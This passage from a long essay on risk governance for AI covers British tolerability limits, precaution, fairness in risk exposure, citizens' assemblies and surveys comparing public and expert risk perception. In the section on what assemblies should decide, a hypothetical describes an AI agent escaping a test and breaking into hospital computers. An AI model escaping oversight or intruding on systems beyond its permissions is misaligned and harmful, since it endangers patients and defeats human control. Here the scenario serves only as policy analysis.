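British safety regulators have long used a rule that combines fixed limits with a weighing of costs. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are so high that the regulator would normally rule out the activity whatever its benefits. Risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable and comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. People tolerate risks in the middle zone in return for a benefit, provided that whoever creates the risk reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

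In the middle zone, HSE can favour safety over cost. For example, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a safeguard that costs 3 units and prevents an expected loss of 2, but HSE could still require it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The limits depend partly on who bears the risk. HSE suggests a maximum annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It also proposes a maximum annual risk of 1 in 5,000 for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people.

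Suppose that the catastrophe in the example would kill at least 50 people, and that the experts' estimates are for a single year. Even their lowest estimate, 0.1%, is five times this limit, so developing now would be intolerable whichever estimate was right. The developer would have to make a catastrophe 500 times less likely to bring the highest estimate below the limit. This is only an illustration, since HSE cautions that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other kinds of risk.

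HSE says its numerical limits "rarely bite", because most industries are much safer than the limits require and because public concern often matters more. In the late 1990s, the average person's risk of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE acted anyway because some landlords were endangering their tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check. It also accepts that an activity may be intolerable even if experts consider its controls adequate, when society, through its democratic processes, does not.

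The approach is less technocratic than its numbers make it look. The limit for accidents with many deaths came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Engineers estimated the risk, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

The approach has also lasted. HSE set it out for nuclear power stations, and regulators increasingly applied it to other major industrial risks. In 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines on what is reasonably practicable but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

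Judging whether a risk is tolerable still requires estimating it, and HSE has a separate procedure for cases where it cannot do so with enough confidence. It invokes the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. Officials then construct credible scenarios and regulate as if one of them were true. For example, they might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and impose very strict controls on it. An AI regulator could similarly assume that criminals will obtain a model and require safeguards that would still work in that case.

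### A fair exchange of risks

All the rules so far can be applied to society as a whole without asking who gains the 10 units and who loses the 1,000. Hansson objects to adding up different people's gains and losses like this. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

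Driving can meet this test because people who endanger one another can all benefit from a system of roads and traffic laws. Hansson's rule therefore avoids the main problem with requiring everyone's consent.

Suppose that in the example the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% and that 100 people would each lose 10 units if it happened. Ten of them are investors, who would share the whole gain of 10 units. The total expected value is positive, at about 5 units, but the other 90 people each have an expected loss of 0.05 and get nothing in return, so Hansson's rule forbids the project. If the company shared the gain equally among all 100 people, each would have an expected gain of about 0.05, and the project might be fair. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, no way of sharing the 10 units could make the project worthwhile for everyone.

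The rule explains why it is troubling that a small clinic faces more attacks because of an AI model it never uses. It is less clear what belongs to the system. An AI company could argue that AI speeds up medical research, and that this benefits the clinic more than the attacks harm it. If any remote benefit counted, the rule would forbid very little. The company would have a much stronger case if it gave the clinic something specific, such as free help repairing its software or compensation after an attack.

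### Precaution in AI policy

AI developers already use a weak form of precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use to make weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule that out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

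Both companies took on some of the burden of proof, since they responded to doubt about the danger by adding protection. But both also released their products, so the rule they followed was much closer to the Rio Declaration than to one that makes a developer wait. In the terms of the example, they added a safeguard whose cost they were willing to bear. These decisions are good evidence that a company can act before it has proof, but weaker evidence that it would do so if precaution meant giving up the product. In each case, the company also judged its own evidence.

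In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher.

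The first condition shifts the burden of proof, as Wingspread does. In the example, where some experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and others at 10%, it would not be met. The second condition addresses the objection that experts have no right to impose a risk on everyone else, even if they agree about it. Because the statement requires both conditions, neither scientists nor the public could overrule the other's objections.

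Sunstein's objection applies to the statement because the statement sets no limit on how much the world should give up while it waits. A prohibition might also leave development to whoever was most willing to break it. Scientists might be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without building and testing something close to it, so the ban could become permanent. Supporters can reply that the prohibition covers only superintelligence, so people could still use less powerful AI to develop medicines. The more of AI's benefits people can get from less powerful systems, the closer the case comes to meeting Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up.

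The statement does not define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to judge when the two conditions are met. Experts can at least publish their estimates and the reasons for them. Public support is harder to establish, since a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly might give different answers.

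## Alternative procedures: who should take part and how

Somebody has to apply whatever rule a society adopts for deciding about AI, so scholars of risk have proposed new procedures as well as new rules. Nearly all of these procedures still include experts, but they change when the experts speak, who questions them and who makes the final decision.

### Letting affected people shape the analysis

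Agencies often consult the public only after the analysts have finished. The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) argues that this is too late, because the analysts have by then chosen which harms to study. It warns that an analysis that takes up only one view of a problem will be inadequate for people who see the problem differently. For example, if engineers estimate only how much an AI model would help criminals rob banks, a hospital that fears losing its patient records will learn little from even an accurate estimate.

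The committee proposed an analytic-deliberative process, in which scientists, officials and affected people go through five steps together. They formulate the problem, design the process, choose which options and outcomes to compare, gather and interpret information, and combine the results for whoever has to decide. They can return to an earlier step whenever a result raises a new question. Experts still do the measuring and modelling, but their task is both "getting the science right" and "getting the right science", and they need the other participants for the second. In the example, the hospital's managers would attend the first meeting and explain that some of their scanners cannot run updated software. The analysts would add attacks on scanners to their list, and the managers would later check whether the results made sense for a working hospital.

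Other reviews had reached similar conclusions. The National Research Council noted that one, on the clean-up of American nuclear weapons sites, said the public should help plan the risk assessment and define its scope. The evidence that this works was thin. The Council admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that there was no clear definition of success.

George Busenberg later studied a dispute over oil tankers in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where the *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in 1989. The oil industry and a citizens' council first sponsored separate studies of how to escort tankers safely, and neither side trusted the other's. They then paid for and supervised a single risk assessment together with government agencies, and accepted its findings. This is only one case, and the parties had to keep dealing with each other, but it suggests that joint control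 of a study can matter as much as its quality.

The process takes time and money. The National Research Council recommended diagnosing each situation first, so that a small decision doesn't get a large procedure. AI developers may also replace a model before the participants have finished a second round. However, the list of harms and affected groups changes more slowly than the models, so a company could agree on the list with hospitals, banks and others once a year and use it for every release in between.

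### Who counts as a reviewer

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, asked when review by other specialists stops being enough. Their paper *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) places problems on a diagram with two axes, the uncertainty of the system and the stakes of the decision. When both are low, applied science can deal with the problem, as when a laboratory tests drinking water for lead. When they are moderate, a client relies on a professional's judgement, as a patient does with a surgeon. When either is high, the problem requires what Funtowicz and Ravetz call post-normal science. Funtowicz describes the typical case as one where facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent.

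An "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue checks the quality of the evidence. According to *Post-Normal Science*, this community includes ordinary people who know the circumstances from experience. Cumbrian farmers, for example, predicted that penning the sheep would spoil the bentonite trial. In AI, a hospital technician may know better than a security researcher how long a clinic leaves a known flaw unrepaired.

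Outsiders also need a way to judge a number they could not have calculated. Funtowicz recommends a "pedigree", a table with a column for each phase in producing or using the information and a ranked list of possibilities in each column. For the number of criminal groups that would use an AI model, one column might list, from best to worst, counts from police records, specialists' estimates and a language model's estimates. Another might place review by independent critics above review by the company's own staff. A poor pedigree is a reason for a minister not to rest a decision on the number, though the number may still be right.

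The diagram is less helpful for choosing between problems. High stakes alone are enough to qualify a decision for extended review, so almost any decision about a powerful AI model qualifies, and a government could not review them all this way. Inviting everyone with a stake also doesn't show how to separate good criticism from bad, which Lewis and colleagues found so hard in the reactor debate. AI companies have a stake too, and they can pay for more reviewers than any clinic can.

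Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, questions whether people should be asking for predictions in the first place. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she calls methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris", because they direct attention to what experts can calculate and away from the rest. She does not want to abolish them, but to add methods that address four subjects:

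- Framing: what is the purpose, and what is the problem? A dangerous hacking model could also be a sign that software firms sell products full of holes.
- Vulnerability: who will be hurt, and why them? Two clinics with the same software may differ greatly if one has no money for a technician.
- Distribution: who benefits and who pays? The software firm with its own security staff gains from the model first.
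- Learning: how can anyone know? After an attack, engineers may conclude that a filter failed, while patients conclude that nobody should have released the model.

Experts can answer parts of all four questions, but nobody can answer the first or third by measurement alone. The questions are a useful check on an assessment that begins with a capability test. But they don't settle what to do when people give different answers, and a company could discuss all four at length in a report and still release the model.

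### Matching participation to the problem

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist, tried to work out how many people should take part in different decisions. His risk governance framework, which the International Risk Governance Council published in 2005, starts with the participants agreeing on what the problem is. Experts then estimate the risk, while social scientists study what people fear about it and why. Officials use both sets of findings to judge whether the risk is tolerable, and then choose and monitor the remedies. Communication with the public continues throughout.

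In Renn's scheme, more people take part as the problem gets harder. He calls a problem complex when many causes interact and experts struggle to trace their effects. The table applies his scheme to an AI model that is good at hacking.

| Problem | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | The regulator's staff | The model leaves a well-known kind of flaw in the programs it writes |
| **Complex** | Outside experts as well | How an attack would spread through connected hospitals |
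| **Uncertain** | Industry and affected groups as well | How many criminals will use the model, and how fast clinics will repair their software |
| **Ambiguous** | The general public as well | Whether the company may read users' conversations to catch criminals |

The regulator's staff can deal with the first problem by requiring a standard fix. Outside experts take up the second by comparing their models of hospital networks and looking for the best estimate. Suppose they agree on how an attack spreads but can say only that criminals will close between two and 40 clinics in a year, because they don't know how people will respond. More debate among the experts would not narrow that range much, so the company and the clinics negotiate how much caution is worthwhile. They might agree that the company will wait six weeks and spend the time helping clinics repair their software. The last problem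 would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many attacks the monitoring would prevent, because people disagree about how much privacy to give up.

A single cyber risk contains all four kinds of problem in Renn's scheme, so the scheme works better when applied to the parts of a risk than to the whole. It also saves effort, because fixing a known flaw doesn't require a citizens' panel.

Renn gives the task of sorting risk problems to a screening board of assessors, officials and representatives of the main interested groups. An AI company on that board would have a reason to call a problem complex instead of ambiguous, because that would bring in more engineers but not the public. Consulting the public after the experts also means that the experts will have to redo their estimates if the public decides that a breach of patient records matters as much as a closed clinic. Renn's preliminary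 stage should catch some of these concerns earlier, if it includes people who would raise them.

### Experts before a jury

Most of these procedures rely on cooperation, but the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would rather have experts argue against each other in public. She worries that a committee that presents a consensus hides its members' disagreements and assumptions from the people who rely on it. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she revives the idea of a science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to act as judges and rule only on the facts. Pamuk doubts that facts and values can be separated so neatly, so in her version rival experts make their cases to a panel of ordinary citizens, who question them and reach a verdict on what to do.

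The procedure could help with value judgements hidden in technical work, such as whether to count a break-in that needed a hint. Citizens could not check every such judgement in a large evaluation. But an opposing expert who wanted to win would look for the few that changed the result and make the company's expert defend them, so citizens would have to understand only those.

However, courts have weaknesses. A fluent expert may beat a better-informed one, and a two-sided debate can make a fringe view look as respectable as the mainstream. Someone also has to choose the experts. When AI experts and superforecasters debated extinction for months in 2022, hardly anyone changed their mind, so citizens should not expect one side to concede. An outside expert would also need access to the company's tests to cross-examine its staff properly.

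An early attempt to set up a science court shows how much depends on the question the court is asked to decide. In the late 1970s, the governor of Minnesota proposed one to settle a dispute between farmers and power companies over a high-voltage line. It never met, because the two sides could not agree on its terms. Pamuk's design would let citizens consider the farmers' broader objections to the line, which Kantrowitz's excluded, but the verdict would be less clear-cut.

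### Advice, vetoes and binding decisions

Even the best procedure achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over. The scale draws on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

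| Level | What the public process does | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | The company writes them |
| **1** | Advises | Citizens make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| **2** | Drafts the decision | The citizens' rules apply unless the company rejects them by a procedure it fixed in advance |
| **3** | Decides | The citizens' rules apply if they are feasible |
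| **4** | Begins automatically | Citizens meet whenever a condition comes true, such as the planned deployment of a new model |
| **5** | Governs itself | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how citizens meet |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years. A high level doesn't guarantee a democratic process. The appointed members of Meta's Oversight Board make binding decisions about individual posts, at level 4, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but only advise, which puts them at level 1.

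Giving participants more power is not always better. If they are badly informed or easy to manipulate, a binding process commits the company to a bad decision. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. Experts contribute to the quality of the process as one source of information, alongside the company and the people most affected.

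On this account, the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision places burdens on outsiders, they cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The choice of a chatbot's colours meets none of these conditions. The safety threshold for releasing a hacking model satisfies all three, at least for a small clinic that never uses the model.

A June 2026 proposal shows how a process can be binding and still leave much of the power outside the group that decides. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, who would select three constitutions for AI models. A constitution here is a document of principles that a developer trains its model to follow. The members would first spend three months learning about AI from material compiled by experts in government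 and industry. They would not draft the constitutions, and AI companies would supply some of the candidates. If every candidate allowed a model to form romantic attachments with users, the council could not forbid it.

A randomly drawn panel of 100 people can represent large groups well but not small ones. If a group makes up 1% of the population, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the panel will include none of its members. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups matter for AI.

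### A world assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call for a citizens' assembly to help slow AI development across the world. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that the industry needed to pace itself. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement between executives is not enough, because companies fear their competitors and governments fear each other. American companies and officials cite the danger of losing to China as a reason to avoid binding rules at home.

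They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each can catch a hare alone, which is a worse meal but a guaranteed one. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the hare. Some invented payoffs for one AI company illustrate this reasoning.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
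| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If q is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. The company should slow down when

4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3.

A company that is 60% sure its rival will slow down will race, and one that is 70% sure will slow down, though both would prefer that everyone slow down. Trust is harder with more rivals. If five rivals must all slow down and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

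The companies need assurance, which Landemore and Tang think consists of verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the thresholds used to judge the models. Confirmation that a company has kept within its own limit will not reassure a rival that thinks the limit is too loose. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Experts would still work inside the companies, but the companies would no longer set the standard for their own models.

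The argument depends on the game being a stag hunt. If racing ahead of a rival who has slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust doesn't help and only enforcement does. Landemore and Tang believe a shared slowdown beats a temporary lead because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks the danger is small, or the lead permanent, would put different payoffs in the table. So the choice of remedy depends partly on the disputed estimates of risk.

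Governments might also refuse to accept a global assembly as a witness to their promises. If an assembly of 100 mirrored the world's population, it would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and might resent having so few of its own. An assembly could still embarrass a government that broke a promise to slow AI development, but its members would have to rely on evaluators whom both governments let in to detect the breach.

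*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly alongside local ones. By August 2026, Landemore thought there might be too little time to start with assemblies. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) sets out a three-tier consultation on what AI is for. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

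The first tier relies on the companies whose power worries her, since they own the chatbots. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI models do not summarise neutrally. She cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, in which the models often had more extreme values than the average respondent. Her remedies are to use several models, report regional differences and use the slower tiers to correct the draft. These remedies work only if the slower tiers take place. She does not expect courts to enforce the final document, and compares its force to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite but also violate.

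Some of the groundwork for public deliberation on AI already exists. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate change as its first subject. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to attach community assemblies to international talks, was working on how to run the assemblies. The more modest first option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) would have regional panels comment on scientific reports and send delegates to summits. This would be easier to arrange because no government would have to give up any authority, but governments could also ignore it more easily.

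### What to leave to specialists

One objection to using citizens' assemblies for AI risk is that they usually meet over several weekends, while an AI system can do damage in an afternoon. Xiyue (2026) answers this objection in a forum post, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, by separating four tasks that people often lump together: setting values, diagnosing an incident, choosing an emergency response and reviewing what officials did.

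Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and starts to break into hospital computers. Engineers have to find out how it got in and which machines it controls. Xiyue would keep an assembly out of this work because it is urgent and specialised, and the details could teach others how to repeat the attack. Officials must also act within hours, perhaps by shutting down a data centre that thousands of businesses use. An assembly can't deliberate that quickly, but it could have met a year earlier to decide how much disruption officials may cause, for how long and on what evidence. Another assembly could judge afterwards whether officials had stayed within those limits.

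This division answers most of the objection about speed. It roughly follows the split between public ends and expert means and has the same weakness, because engineers who must judge whether an agent is still active on a network have to choose what counts as a sign of activity.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Members of an assembly can decide how many closed clinics are too many without seeing instructions for an attack. But to judge whether officials acted reasonably, they need to know what the officials knew, and the company or the government may control that information. An assembly that saw only an official summary might approve conduct it would condemn after seeing the full record. Its organisers could let a few members, or an investigator chosen by the assembly, examine the confidential evidence and report back. The other members would then have to trust those people, much as they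 now trust evaluators.

Leaving goals to the public and methods to experts also understates how much the public needs to know, since people often revise their goals once they learn what reaching them would involve. Experts have to describe the options, and their descriptions can influence the decision. Hearing from rival experts, as in Pamuk's court, is one protection against this.

### Whether participation is the right remedy

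In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues first that demands for democratic legitimacy apply to political power, which much of AI does not involve. Second, legislatures, courts and regulators already govern technology, so new forums would duplicate them. Third, participation takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own. Fourth, participants can overlook moral problems, including harm to people who are absent. Fifth, participation is the wrong response to many of the injustices people complain about.

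It is easy to underestimate how much time public deliberation takes. If 100 citizens spent ten days on each of 50 decisions a year, they would use 50,000 days, or roughly the full-time work of 200 people. Payment and random selection would make this burden fairer but would not reduce it. The time required is a weaker objection to a single assembly that sets a risk tolerance for many releases.

The first objection is strongest against panels on ordinary products. A bank's fraud filter needs to work and to treat customers fairly, and the bank can achieve both without an assembly. The objection is weaker when a company exposes millions of people to attacks they cannot avoid, even if the company holds no public office. *Democratic AI is Possible* answers the charge of duplication by arguing that companies can decide faster than governments can regulate, and that AI crosses borders. Both points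 are true, but they are also reasons to improve governments. Himmelreich himself wants to make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, which could mean requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and answer to elected representatives.

Critics on the other side distrust experts but also doubt that panels will help. They argue that adding participation to a technocratic system is itself a technocratic fix, because it treats a conflict over power as a lack of good methods. The anthropologist Steve Rayner found that when ordinary people talk about risk, they ask whether they can trust the institutions in charge, who will pay if something goes wrong, and whether anyone respected their right to consent. A company can hold an excellent public forum without resolving any of these questions. On this view, political contest decides who governs technology, and instead of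 designing another workshop, scholars should study why executives and officials resist outside control.

GM Nation? supports this criticism, because ministers could ignore its participants. The Democracy Levels address part of it by making it harder for a company to present an advisory process as shared power. But a company moves up the scale only if it chooses to, and unless it has bound itself legally, it can later back out, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A parliament could make a citizens' decision binding by law, but to get such a law passed, people would have to win the political contest that these critics describe.

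Winning a political dispute takes organisation, which an assembly of strangers lacks. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars of AI pay too much attention to temporary panels and too little to lasting groups, such as parties, unions, churches and patients' associations. People in these groups have interests to defend and, unlike panel members, expect to deal with their opponents again, so they have a reason to compromise and accept defeat. The essay cites France, where President Macron's assemblies seem not to have relieved discontent with politics. Xiyue admires one of these assemblies, on climate, for turning a distant target into concrete proposals. Both views could be right, since a panel can write good proposals without changing how the public feels about the government.

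The essay's main example is an American algorithm that decides which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first and took part throughout, but they later had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had other ideas of what was fair. A young patient would gain more years from a kidney, while an older one may have waited longer. Agreement took ten years and left some people unhappy, but most of those involved could accept it.

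Ten years is far too long for a decision about a particular AI model. Patients with kidney disease can organise because they know who they are, but the future victims of a cyberattack cannot organise against a model they don't yet know endangers them. A random draw can at least include people like them. An assembly and a lasting group could also do different jobs. If an assembly persuaded a company to help clinics repair their software, an association of clinics would still exist two years later and could notice if the help had stopped.

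## Surveys comparing the public with experts

Whether public participation would improve decisions about AI depends partly on why ordinary people and experts disagree about danger. If people fear a technology because they overestimate how many people it will kill, better information should reduce their fear. If they fear it because it could kill many people at once, or because nobody asked for their consent, the experts' assessments may omit something relevant. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart for more than 50 years, first for technologies such as nuclear power and recently for AI.

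### Inferring preferences from behaviour

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits to infer which risks people accept. He assumed that past accident records reveal lasting preferences. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his conclusion that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Starr also thought that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

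If his ratio held for AI, someone who accepted a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying in a dangerous sport would accept only a 1-in-10-million annual chance of dying because of an AI model they never chose to use.

Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. Acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve was based on only three points (cars, airlines and electric power), and many people would call flying voluntary. Because the exponents differ so much, the ratio of acceptable voluntary risk to acceptable involuntary risk changes with the benefit. If it were 1,000 at one level of benefit, it would be only about 50 at twice that level.

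Starr's estimates of benefits were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another method gave about $100. Under his cubic rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap he found between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control matter to people, and they noted that others often cited Starr without his caveats.

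A more basic difficulty is that people may put up with a risk they don't find acceptable, or not know about it. Car travel grew about sevenfold as it became safer, but incomes grew about fourfold in the same period, so travel may have grown because more people could afford a car. Similarly, the number of people who use chatbots is weak evidence of how much danger from AI they would accept, since people who avoid chatbots face much of the danger too.

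### Asking people directly

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began surveying people about risk, starting with 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, who rated 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered existing risks unacceptably high, which contradicts the idea that people accept whatever risks they live with. But they would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, as Starr had supposed.

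*Rating the Risks* compares League members, students and members of a community service club with only 15 experts. Participants ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times the risk. The League members and students ranked nuclear power first and the club members ranked it eighth, while the experts thought it much safer. But the experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the laypeople did.

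The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The laypeople's scores followed the estimates only moderately.

Everyone also rated the items on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is delayed and how much people dread it. The experts and laypeople gave similar ratings, but they disagreed about what makes something risky. The laypeople's risk scores rose with dread and with the chance that an accident would be fatal. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, even though the experts agreed that nuclear power was unfamiliar, dreaded and potentially catastrophic.

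Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such patterns, reduced them to two factors, which researchers usually call dread and unfamiliarity. An AI system that might cause a catastrophe would probably score high on both, so the public would likely rate it as riskier than its expected death toll alone suggests.

Some of the fear of nuclear power depended on beliefs about deaths. When asked to imagine a disastrous year, nearly 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 1 in 2 million a year for 100 reactors. But that study is a poor standard for judging the public, because its death toll leaves out people who would die of cancer years later and, as Lewis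 and colleagues found, its margins of error were too narrow.

### Error, or a wider idea of risk?

Slovic argued in 1987 that laypeople sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns. Someone can fear a single disaster that wipes out a town more than scattered accidents that kill as many people over time without miscounting the deaths. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve also distinguishes these two cases, so experts who equate risk with annual deaths use a narrower definition than some risk analysts recommend.

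Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, worried about the cost of following public fears. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described a case he had heard as a judge, about spending $9.3 million to finish cleaning a waste site in New Hampshire. The extra work would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small, politically insulated group of expert officials to set priorities across government. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses a similar charge by the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi, that officials overreact to rare, conspicuous dangers and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. She points out that most premature deaths do not happen in collective disasters.

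In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) argues that people fear some things that are not dangerous and neglect others that are, because they have limited time and ability to think about risks. He wants insulated experts to correct for this with cost-benefit analysis.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan offers a third explanation, that people judge dangers in ways that fit their picture of a good society. Someone who values free enterprise, for example, may doubt that an industry is dangerous because admitting it would justify regulation. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that this explains disagreements among experts as well as among the public. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, a reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that dismissing public perceptions as mere failures of reasoning is incompatible with a commitment to democracy.

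In a later experiment by Kahan and colleagues, participants had to work out what a table of invented results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited the person's politics. Giving people better evidence may therefore not be enough to make them agree.

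Sunstein replies that this cultural bias is a product of limited rationality. A busy person may reasonably copy the beliefs of people who share their values, and will sometimes copy a mistake. He is right that a cultural motive does not make a belief true, since whether gun control reduces crime is a question of fact. But his reply does not address the example of the town. A government can correct someone about the number of deaths without overruling their view that a disaster is worse than scattered accidents.

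Kahan and colleagues concede that cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from a divisive struggle over values, because it does not specify whose vision of society a regulation favours. Sunstein did not claim this advantage for it. Kahan and colleagues would still prefer procedures that let the public influence regulation while keeping it rational.

### American voters and AI researchers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares the views of 396 registered American voters with those of 118 AI researchers from around the world, surveyed in October 2023. Participants considered 18 possible harms over the next decade or two, including job losses, terrorist attacks and human extinction. They used sliders to rate each harm's likelihood from 0 to 100% and its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

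Voters rated the harms as both more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for damage. Both groups considered existential harms less likely than economic ones but much worse. The voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not claim to know which group is closer to the truth. Voters might be reacting to frightening topics, and AI researchers might have reasons to play down risks they help create.

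The voters were also much more likely to want AI development slowed or paused. The order of the questions may have contributed, since everyone had just rated 18 harms and no benefits. The sample was also small. After adjusting it to match the electorate, the researchers treated it as equivalent to about 141 randomly chosen voters, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a result near 50%.

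More than half of the voters and more than half of the researchers wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose the companies, so the researchers trusted the industry less than the voters did. Because the international option was so broad, someone who wanted a binding treaty had to give the same answer as someone who wanted charities to take charge. None of the options gave citizens a direct role, so the survey can't show whether people want one.

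### Risks and benefits in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covers the perceived benefits of AI as well as its risks. A survey of risks alone cannot show whether people think AI is worth having. The study surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who worked on AI, mostly in Germany. Each person saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and rated each outcome's likelihood, its risk to them personally, its usefulness and whether it would be good or bad overall.

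On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating for risk was 19, compared with 35 for the public. For usefulness, the experts' average was 15 and the public's was −5. Both groups' overall verdicts were negative on average, at −4 for the experts and −20 for the public. Four of the statements show different kinds of disagreement that these averages conceal.

| Within ten years, AI… | Group | Likelihood | Risk | Usefulness | Good or bad |
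|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **destroys many jobs** | Experts | 57 | 46 | 13 | 3 |
| | Public | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
| **drives cars independently** | Experts | 60 | −11 | 55 | 50 |
| | Public | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
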